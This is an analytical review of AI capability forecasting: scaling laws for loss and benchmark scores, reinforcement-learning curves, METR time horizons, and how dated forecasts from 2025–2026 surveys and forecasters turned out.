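Even a curve chosen without bias from plenty of data can predict poorly once new training methods arrive. Ge and colleagues proposed a second model to show how such methods could also make growth look steadier than it is. They treated capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning training. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing well after the first curve levels off and stops only when the last one does.

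If this is right, the straight line on METR's graph depends on new methods arriving before the old ones are exhausted. The dates are less convincing. The fit put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, but horizons were doubling every 3.6 months in METR's November update. The model is useful as a warning but hard to test, because it can fit any later result by adding another technology.

Ge and colleagues stressed the risk of a slowdown, but the serious errors so far have mostly been underestimates. Reasoning models improved faster than earlier trends implied, so forecasts based on those trends were too low on both Epoch AI's index and METR's scale. An unreliable trend is as good a reason to prepare for faster progress as for slower progress, though sceptics of extrapolation are sometimes assumed to expect a slowdown.

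### How much better experiments can fix

Some of the irregularity in Lourie and colleagues' data probably comes from the models being small. None had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and a GPT-3 model of about that size scored under 1% on three-digit addition. A task with no trend at that scale may be too hard for every model in the study. This explanation doesn't help forecasters much, because they have to work from small models before the large one exists.

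Noisy benchmarks are easier to fix. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested 465 models on 30 benchmarks and measured how much scores on each benchmark fluctuated during training. Scaling laws predicted scores less accurately on the noisier benchmarks. Less noisy benchmarks should make some of the irregular tasks predictable, but they can't help on a task where larger models consistently do worse.

Two of the sceptics have since found that poor tuning explains much of the trouble with small models, at least for loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, varying the learning rate and other hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.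 Most researchers never search that widely, so they may have blamed small models for problems caused by poor settings.

The same paper relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two architectures without knowing what either will be able to do. This is a substantive reply to the sceptics, but it supports a more modest use of scaling laws than forecasting capabilities. The method also fails when the training data change, as the comparison of C4 and RedPajama suggested.

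Even with good tuning, the scaling laws held for only about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Further out, estimates from separate samples of runs diverged, mostly because they differed in the loss that would remain for a perfect model. The small models' losses provide almost no information about that limit because none of them comes near it.

Three papers report smaller errors from newer methods for predicting task scores: *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, standard curves missed by a median of 21 percentage points on tasks where the smaller models scored near zero, which supports the sceptics' complaint about older methods.

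Lourie, Hu and Cho had allowed for such improvements. They wrote that task-level scaling laws were unreliable "under current practice", and compared them to early neural networks, which were hard to train until researchers learned how. The 39% also reflects the methods of the time. It comes from one set of fairly small models and one type of curve, and there is no good reason to expect the same percentage for frontier models in 2026.

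The objection about fitting choices is harder to answer. More careful training and cleaner benchmarks reduce the number of curves that fit, but Mlodozeniec and Frei found large disagreements even in loss, which is the best-measured quantity. Forecasters can at least publish the whole range of curves that fit about equally well instead of only the best one. For many existing scaling laws, that range would probably be too wide to support the decisions people want to base on them.

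The sceptics' case is weakest against forecasts of broad trends. Average performance can be predictable even when results on individual tasks are irregular, and horizons have kept growing despite disputes about how to measure them. The sceptics' case is much stronger against a precise forecast of one ability based on models that barely have it, especially if the developer plans to change the training data or method.

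## Is the gap between predicting loss and predicting capability narrowing?

A developer can avoid several of the problems sceptics raise by training small models with the same recipe and data as the planned large one, and testing them all the same way. The developer then knows each model's loss and compute exactly, and differences between model families can't add noise to the curve. A developer in this position should be the most likely to predict capability as accurately as loss.

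### Forecasts up to 2024

OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fit a power law to the losses of smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began. The prediction was very accurate. For capability they chose HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed:

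−(mean log pass rate) = α C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are constants estimated from the small models. The formula doesn't work for problems that a small model never solves, because the measured pass rate is then zero and its logarithm is infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very close for the third-easiest group, which is the one shown in the published graph. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

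OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them better evidence than a backtest, although outsiders saw them only along with the results. But they don't fully capture GPT-4's coding ability, partly because the mean logarithm of the pass rates doesn't determine the average score. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 81% have the same mean logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 9%, but the average score is 41% for the first pair and 9% for the second. Sorting the problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, but it doesn't help with the 15 excluded problems. A forecast would have been most informative for those, because the small models could probably hardly solve them.

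Gadre and colleagues, whose models were later used for the 39% finding, forecast both loss and task performance for the same large models, so their results measure the gap directly. They could predict loss from experiments that used 1/300 of a large model's compute, but they needed at least 1/20 of that compute to predict the average error rate over 17 tasks. The error forecast was within about 4% of the true rate, but small models already clearly beat chance on all 17 tasks, and single tasks were much harder to predict.

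Meta's Llama 3 team (2024) forecast benchmark accuracy in two steps. They first used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answer to each question, then converted that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a very long range for a capability forecast, and slightly underestimated the largest model's score. But the team fit the sigmoid partly to finished Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute than the small models in the first step, so only the first step had to extrapolate that far.

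Bhagia and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested a similar two-step method on more tasks. Their "model ladder" is a series of small models that together took about 1% as much compute to train as the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks but missed by an average of nearly 7 points on four others. Scores on the badly predicted tasks also tended to fluctuate more during training. The method needs a fixed correct answer whose probability researchers can measure, and it isn't obvious what would replace this for a task such as writing a program, which has many correct solutions.

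### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argued that the intermediate step does more harm than good, because errors in the predicted loss grow when the second curve converts them into accuracy. They dropped it and fit a curve directly to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies −log Q by the same number. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% with the first tenfold increase, the formula predicts 59% after the second and 74% after the third. The ordinary sigmoid, which multiplies the odds by the same number each time, predicts 64% and 83%. Both curves are S-shaped and fit the first two scores equally well.

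The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fit the curve to those that used at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on an easy science test to 5.6 on GSM8K's word problems. In a second comparison, the direct method's average error was 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fit the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did, but predicted the larger models worse.

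This is good evidence that forecasting in two steps reduces accuracy, at least on one developer's models. It is weaker evidence that capabilities can be forecast far ahead, because the forecasts covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute. The new formula was compared only with other fitted laws, so it isn't clear how much it improves on a straight line through the last few points. Krajewski and colleagues report that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. They also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance as too noisy, but a developer trying to predict when a new ability will appear has only such scores to work with.

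*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tested a longer range. It measured how often each of the Pythia models, an open family with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, solved problems from a set of 128 in GSM8K. It then predicted the largest model's result from smaller and smaller subsets of the others. With one attempt per problem, the error settled at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. When the fit included only models further from the target, the fitted constants became unreliable.

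The same team tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The constants in this formula stayed nearly the same even when the team fit it to models trained with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Despite this stability, its forecasts were only about as accurate as those based on compute. To use it for an untrained model, a forecaster would also have to predict that probability, which brings back the two-step problem.

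### Forecasting a run that has already started

Once the large run has begun, a developer can also use its early results to predict later ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network that predicts a model's later benchmark scores from those in the first 20% of training. The network learned from 144 earlier runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training text. On new runs, including some from unfamiliar model families, its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy.

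The comparison was uneven in both directions. The researchers gave the logistic curves the model's true later losses, which a real forecaster would have had to predict, but not the run's early task scores, which turned out to matter most. A version of the network with no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement, and adding the average loss didn't help. The network is therefore mainly a good way to extend a series of scores, and we learn little from it about how loss turns into capability. The paper's main comparison also lacks a baseline in which each score stays where it was at the 20% mark, which would probably be hard to beat on tasks where progress is slow.

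The network estimates its own uncertainty well, which few of these methods attempt. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores. It also picked the better of two training configurations 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. The network is useful for deciding whether to stop a run early, but not whether to start one, because it needs scores from early in the run. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, so the result may not apply to programming or other tasks in which the model writes out an answer.

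Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, addressed the problem of near-zero scores more directly. They gave a model a worked solution and checked, token by token, how well it predicted what came next. A model that can't solve a problem alone may still rank the crucial step highly when it sees the steps before it, so this measure can improve while the benchmark score stays at zero. The team combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to make 80 proxy metrics. The worked solutions came from strong language models, and the team kept those that reached a wrong answer.

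The proxies were best at ranking. The team used them to compare 25 collections of training text by training tiny models on each. Using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter target model, the best proxy put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order. Matching this with ordinary benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute. A combination of proxies also ranked 18 finished reasoning models on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the combination. Its rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. A ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two sets of training data, but predicting which model will be better is much easier than predicting whether either will be able to do a particular thing.

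The team's forecasts of actual scores are less convincing. They used the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 points using proxies, 5.9 using loss and 5.5 using compute, but proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On an easy science test, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. On another, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points and the compute forecast by almost nothing. Because the errors vary this much and come from a single run, much of the proxies' average advantage could be luck. The benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tests, so the experiment did not show that proxies can forecast scores on the hard reasoning problems for which they seem most promising.

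### What loss can still predict

Loss remains a good guide to capability when the data and tests stay the same, even though Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula does not use it and the neural network gains little from it. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a single curve related loss to task performance for models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text.

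Small models, however, score close to chance on GSM8K and HumanEval, so for such benchmarks the paper replaced accuracy with a measure of how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer. This measure is itself a kind of loss, so the curve relates one loss to another and avoids the conversion into right and wrong answers, where most of the unpredictability arises. For easier tasks the paper used accuracy, but averaged it over five benchmarks. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on single tasks still varies considerably between checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training), especially for small models. Gadre and colleagues found the same contrast between averages and single tasks in 2024.

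Forecasts of loss are also improving, so better capability forecasts would not necessarily narrow the gap. According to *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for predicting loss can be wrong by several percent for models that are unusually large or small for the amount of text they train on, such as small models trained on a lot of text. *Skaling* adds an interaction between model size and data. The new formula matched the older one's accuracy with up to ten times less compute for the small runs used to fit it.

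Keeping the training recipe fixed seems to matter more than the choice of formula. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fit curves to versions of two Llama 2 models to predict scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation from training compute and prompt length, and tested the curves on five other models. For Llama 2 70B, which has the same recipe and about five times the compute, the errors on the three tasks were 0.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points, an average of 1.9. For the four models from other families, the average error was 6.8 points, and the curves underestimated one small Gemma model's common-sense score by 26 points. One same-family model is too few to establish the size of the difference, but an outsider applying one developer's curve to another's model should expect larger errors.

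### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

All these forecasts concern models during or after pretraining, but before reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model attempts problems, is rewarded for correct answers, and becomes more likely to produce similar answers. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore have different abilities if their developers use different amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. Those amounts have grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

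Khatri and colleagues asked whether progress within a reinforcement learning run is predictable. They fit this sigmoid to the model's pass rate:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. In the largest test, the team fit the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. The team also extended a larger model's curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and the results closely followed that curve too.

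This match is less impressive if the model was already near its ceiling. Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 2. It reaches 45% at C_mid, 54% at twice that compute and 58% at four times. A further doubling adds only about one point, so a forecast of no change would be nearly right. The team's fitted ceilings also differed by about 2 points across three runs of the same recipe. A match over one doubling of compute is useful for comparing training methods, which was the paper's main purpose, but it isn't a demanding test of long-range forecasting.

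The target was also close to the training data. The team randomly removed 1,000 problems from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, trained on the rest, and predicted the pass rate on those 1,000. Scores on AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose along with the pass rate, but the team did not present its curve as a forecast of AIME scores. In some runs with small batches (fewer problems per training step), progress on outside benchmarks stalled while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising. So reinforcement learning has a gap similar to the one between loss and capability, in this case between the pass rate on problems like those in training and performance on other benchmarks.

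The curve is also specific to a training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes were too unstable to extrapolate, and some broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on material further from the training problems. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fit curves to the first 200 steps of each run and predicted results up to step 350, which is nearly twice the compute. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average score were reliable, but forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable.

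The team also compared the sigmoid with a straight line plotted against the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the other model levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The early data could not have shown which curve would fit which run. The team had also given a model from Google's Gemma family the same mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics and coding its scores moved in the opposite direction to Qwen's. A forecaster who knew exactly how much a model would improve at mathematics could still have been wrong about whether it would get better or worse at something else.

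There is evidence on the other side. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages together by training small models to play chess. The models learned from records of human games, then from examples of reasoning about positions, and finally through reinforcement learning on puzzles. The team varied model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 combinations, and summarised the results in one formula:

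score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Reinforcement learning strengthened the link between pretraining loss and puzzle scores. Their rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute rose from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. Loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just before it began. A plausible explanation is that earlier training leaves some models less able than others to apply what they learned, and reinforcement learning reduces those differences. A similar pattern appeared in mathematics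 across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Every chess model had the same kind of pretraining data, the same second stage and the same kind of reward, and the puzzles tested what the rewards had trained. When the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, they used its measured pretraining loss instead of predicting that too. They also made forecasts for models of up to 2 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest one they had trained, but there are no results to check those forecasts against. The formula also failed on easy puzzles, where strong models were already near the top score. Reinforcement learning need not widen the gap again if a developer keeps the same training recipe, but frontier developers keep changing theirs.

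### Comparing like with like

The forecasts differ so much in range and target that their errors mean little side by side without the conditions.

| Forecast | Target | Range in compute | Error | Tasks | Result already known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Log pass rate on groups of coding problems | 1,000× | Small on the published graph | 1, without its 15 hardest problems | No, but published with the result |
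| Gadre and colleagues | Average error rate | 20× | Within about 4% of the error rate | 17, averaged | Yes |
| Llama 3 team | Accuracy | About 10,000× for the first step | Slightly too low | 1 | Published with the result |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy | Small models cost 1% of the targets' compute | Within 2 points on four tasks, nearly 7 on average on the others | 8 | Published with the result |
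| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy | Up to 6.7× | 2.0 points | 12 | Yes |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Log pass rate on word problems | About 100× | About 10% of the logarithm | 1 | Yes |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Later accuracy in the same run | Up to 5× | 2.0 points | 66 | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | Final accuracy in the same run | 18× | 2.4 points | 10 | Yes |
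| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate on problems like those in training | 2× to 3× | Small on the published graph | 1 main set | No, they extended the run to check |
| Cheng and colleagues | Accuracy after more reinforcement learning | Nearly 2× | Small for mathematics, larger for coding and planning | Several | No, they extended the runs to check |

The newer forecasts cover more tasks and report their errors more fully, but they don't extrapolate over a larger range of compute. Forecasts covering many tasks have errors of about 2 points only when they extrapolate to 5 to 18 times the compute. The long-range forecasts from 2023 and 2024 covered one or a few tasks, chosen partly because they were suitable for forecasting. Comparing the 2024 and 2026 errors therefore doesn't establish a trend.

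The best evidence of progress comes from experiments that compared old and new methods on the same models over the same range. Krajewski and colleagues' formula cut the error of the two-step method by about two-thirds, the neural network cut the error of logistic curves by 44%, and Patel and colleagues' proxies cut the error of predictions from loss and compute by more than half. In each case the researchers who proposed the new method also set up the old one, which probably makes the improvements look larger than they are, but three improvements of this size from separate groups are still hard to dismiss.

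### Who can forecast better now

The gap has probably narrowed somewhat for developers with their own small models. They can now expect to predict scores on many standard benchmarks to within a few points for a model with about ten times the compute of their largest small model, provided that the data stay the same and the small models already score above chance. Errors will be larger on some tasks, and forecasts at a hundred times the compute are much less certain. Forecasts of abilities that small models lack entirely show little sign of improvement, and reinforcement learning has added a training stage for which forecasts hold mainly on problems like those in training. In 2023, OpenAI could already predict loss from models with a tenth of the compute of those it used to predict coding performance, and nothing published since shows that this difference has shrunk.

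The gap has hardly narrowed for outsiders. Most of these methods need a series of small models, scores from early in a training run, or the probabilities behind each answer, and frontier developers rarely release any of these for their best models. Outsiders can fit boundaries across many developers' models, but the boundaries don't forecast a particular model's score. Proxy metrics help outsiders compare open models, though only ones that already exist.

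In a fair test, a developer would publish capability forecasts, with 80% ranges, before its next large training run. The new model would use at least a hundred times the compute of the largest small model in the fit. Someone outside the company would choose the tasks, and the small models should score close to zero on at least half of them. The forecasts should cover the model both after pretraining and after reinforcement learning, to show which stage caused the errors. The developer would also publish a loss forecast from the same small models and a simple straight-line forecast for every task. The gap would have closed for that developer if, over several such runs, the capability forecasts clearly beat the straight lines and came close to the true scores, using small models that took no more compute than those needed to forecast loss. Large developers already train the small models needed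 for this test, so the main added drawback for them would be the risk of publishing forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

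## How forecasts made in advance turned out

Most dated forecasts of AI capabilities have come from human judgment, and only a few from fitted formulas. Among the formulas, the preregistered curves of Ruan and colleagues held up fairly well but required the new models' scores on other tests. METR's seven-month doubling time turned out to be too long.

### A formula's forecast for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks the following January. In their backtests, the best of six methods had started from release date instead of compute, but it needed scores on a set of standard benchmarks, which weren't available for every frontier model. The team therefore used the runner-up, which had a typical error of 9.5 points. It predicts a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick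 the better one, and converts the rating into a benchmark score:

Elo rating = c × release date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × Elo rating + f)

The team estimated c and d from the best models of their time, and e and f from every model scored on the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best agents, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and extra computation to get the best performance from a model. Their simple agent gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed it 50 messages. With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62%. For January 2026, the formula gave 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best ones, although the figures are 55% and 85% elsewhere in the paper.

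The best reported score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. The formula assumed that scores could reach 100%, which may explain part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and the many models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the full set. But a ceiling near 90% doesn't explain why the best agent scored only 81%.

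The 54% forecast can't be fairly compared with the same result, because the 80.9% came from an agent with much better elicitation. A fair test would run the best model of January 2026 in the team's own agent, but no such score seems to have been published. Even scores from a single organisation can be hard to compare over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a February 2026 upgrade to its agent software and token limits that raised scores significantly. The same page cites a leaderboard on which agents have only a command line, where GPT-5 Mini, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 59.9%. That leaderboard doesn't have exactly the same limits, but if a small model could score above 54% with such a basic agent, the forecast was probably too low for the best model five months later.

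The other forecasts for January 2026 were too low. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the formula predicted 66% for the best agents, and the best score was 82%. It predicted 55% for simple agents, but again there is no matching result. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. The forecast was 0.73, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.13, though on only five of the seven problems. The RE-Bench scores used to fit the formula came from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the best performance out of the models, so better elicitation could explain a good part of that gap.

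Pimpale and colleagues had warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models and that progress might be faster than they forecast. They also noted that some of their backtests covered only two months, which gave them little evidence of how the method would do over a year. Their forecasts missed by 6 and 16 points on the two benchmarks scored in percentages, so the backtest error of 9.5 points was still a reasonable guide.

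### The same benchmarks, forecast by people

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked about the same three benchmarks at almost the same time. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Respondents also forecast 60% on OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks, and 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The results were 72.6% on OSWorld and 40.7% on FrontierMath.

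On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error was about 10 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30 points, even starting from the scores of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The respondents were therefore good at judging how much would change in a year, but those who answered after the announcement had a considerable advantage. They could see that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%.

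Epoch AI also looked at the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had expected the benchmark to stay hard and had not extrapolated existing trends. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. A forecast of the best reported score is partly a forecast of what companies will choose to publish, not only of what models can do, and fitting a curve to past scores doesn't account for that choice.

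AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But the half with shorter timelines forecast the benchmark results no more accurately than the other half, so general optimism about AI doesn't seem to explain the survey's good results.

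Respondents did worse on questions less related to benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% probability for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Answering 50% to all three questions would have earned a slightly better Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.26, where lower is better).

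Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who came third in the survey, wrote in a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Cotra noted that people usually accuse forecasters of the opposite mistakes.

### The fast progress expected in 2025

Two prominent predictions from early 2025 were too aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described how AI might develop through 2027 and included many checkable figures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures for 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they added that later data put the pace at about 75%. At that pace, a change the scenario expected within a year would take about 16 months.

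The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade depends on several choices, all made by people with a stake in the result. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these figures less informative. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The published curve is the right one for scoring a dated forecast, because readers had no other trajectory.

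Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had also thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025. In August of that year, Greenblatt described what this would have looked like by then: a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, a nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified, and 75% to 80% on Cybench. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt had never called very fast progress the most likely outcome, so this wasn't strictly a failed forecast. But the slower progress led Greenblatt to lower the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt now expected time horizons to double every 170 days for the next two years.

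The fast progress then came a few months later than forecast. The best Cybench score was above 80% by the end of December, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed a time horizon of 8 hours in February 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with a doubling time of 170 days gives a horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026. By then, recent models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though METR had changed its tasks again. Greenblatt's August revision was reasonable given how ordinary progress had been that year, but it made the forecast for the following year less accurate.

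### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and other experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 was soon credited with 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

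A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so this result is less dramatic than it looks. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the median forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two solved problems. Sources disagree about the score. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best result at the end of 2025 at 53%. Both scores are far above the forecast.

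Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored several of his own forecasts in that article. He had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was also higher than most, and it was too low as well. Three of his five formal forecasts were inside their stated intervals or on track to be, and the other two were much too low.

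Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will badly underestimate future scores on a benchmark where models have just begun to succeed.

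Most of the panel expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd says this happened in April. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file lists an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, with a range of 1.6 to 6.7, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model appeared in April, but METR published the estimate on 8 May, according to the update log on its page. If the central estimate is right, the panel's forecast was about eight months too late, though the range allows for a smaller error. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, had not yet resolved when Todd reviewed it in October.

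The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list with a million-dollar reward for each. According to Todd, an AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026. Todd's own forecast was little better, a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027.

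### Cotra's forecast and its retraction

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecast was somewhat above the long-run trend because Cotra thought growth might have sped up.

According to its log, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected an error in its method on 3 March, which lowered the model's horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Two days later, Cotra withdrew the January forecast as much too conservative. Cotra gave little weight to the 12-hour figure, which had a very large margin of error, and more to the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people over 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With ten months still to go, Cotra no longer thought it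 plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

It is too early to say whether the retraction improved the forecast. If the best models' horizon in November was about a working week, or 40 hours, it was at the upper edge of Cotra's January range. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 53 hours by the end of December, which is closer to the original 24 hours than to 100. But the November figure comes from new tasks, some of them open-ended. Cotra's revised forecast was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the same models might do better on those.

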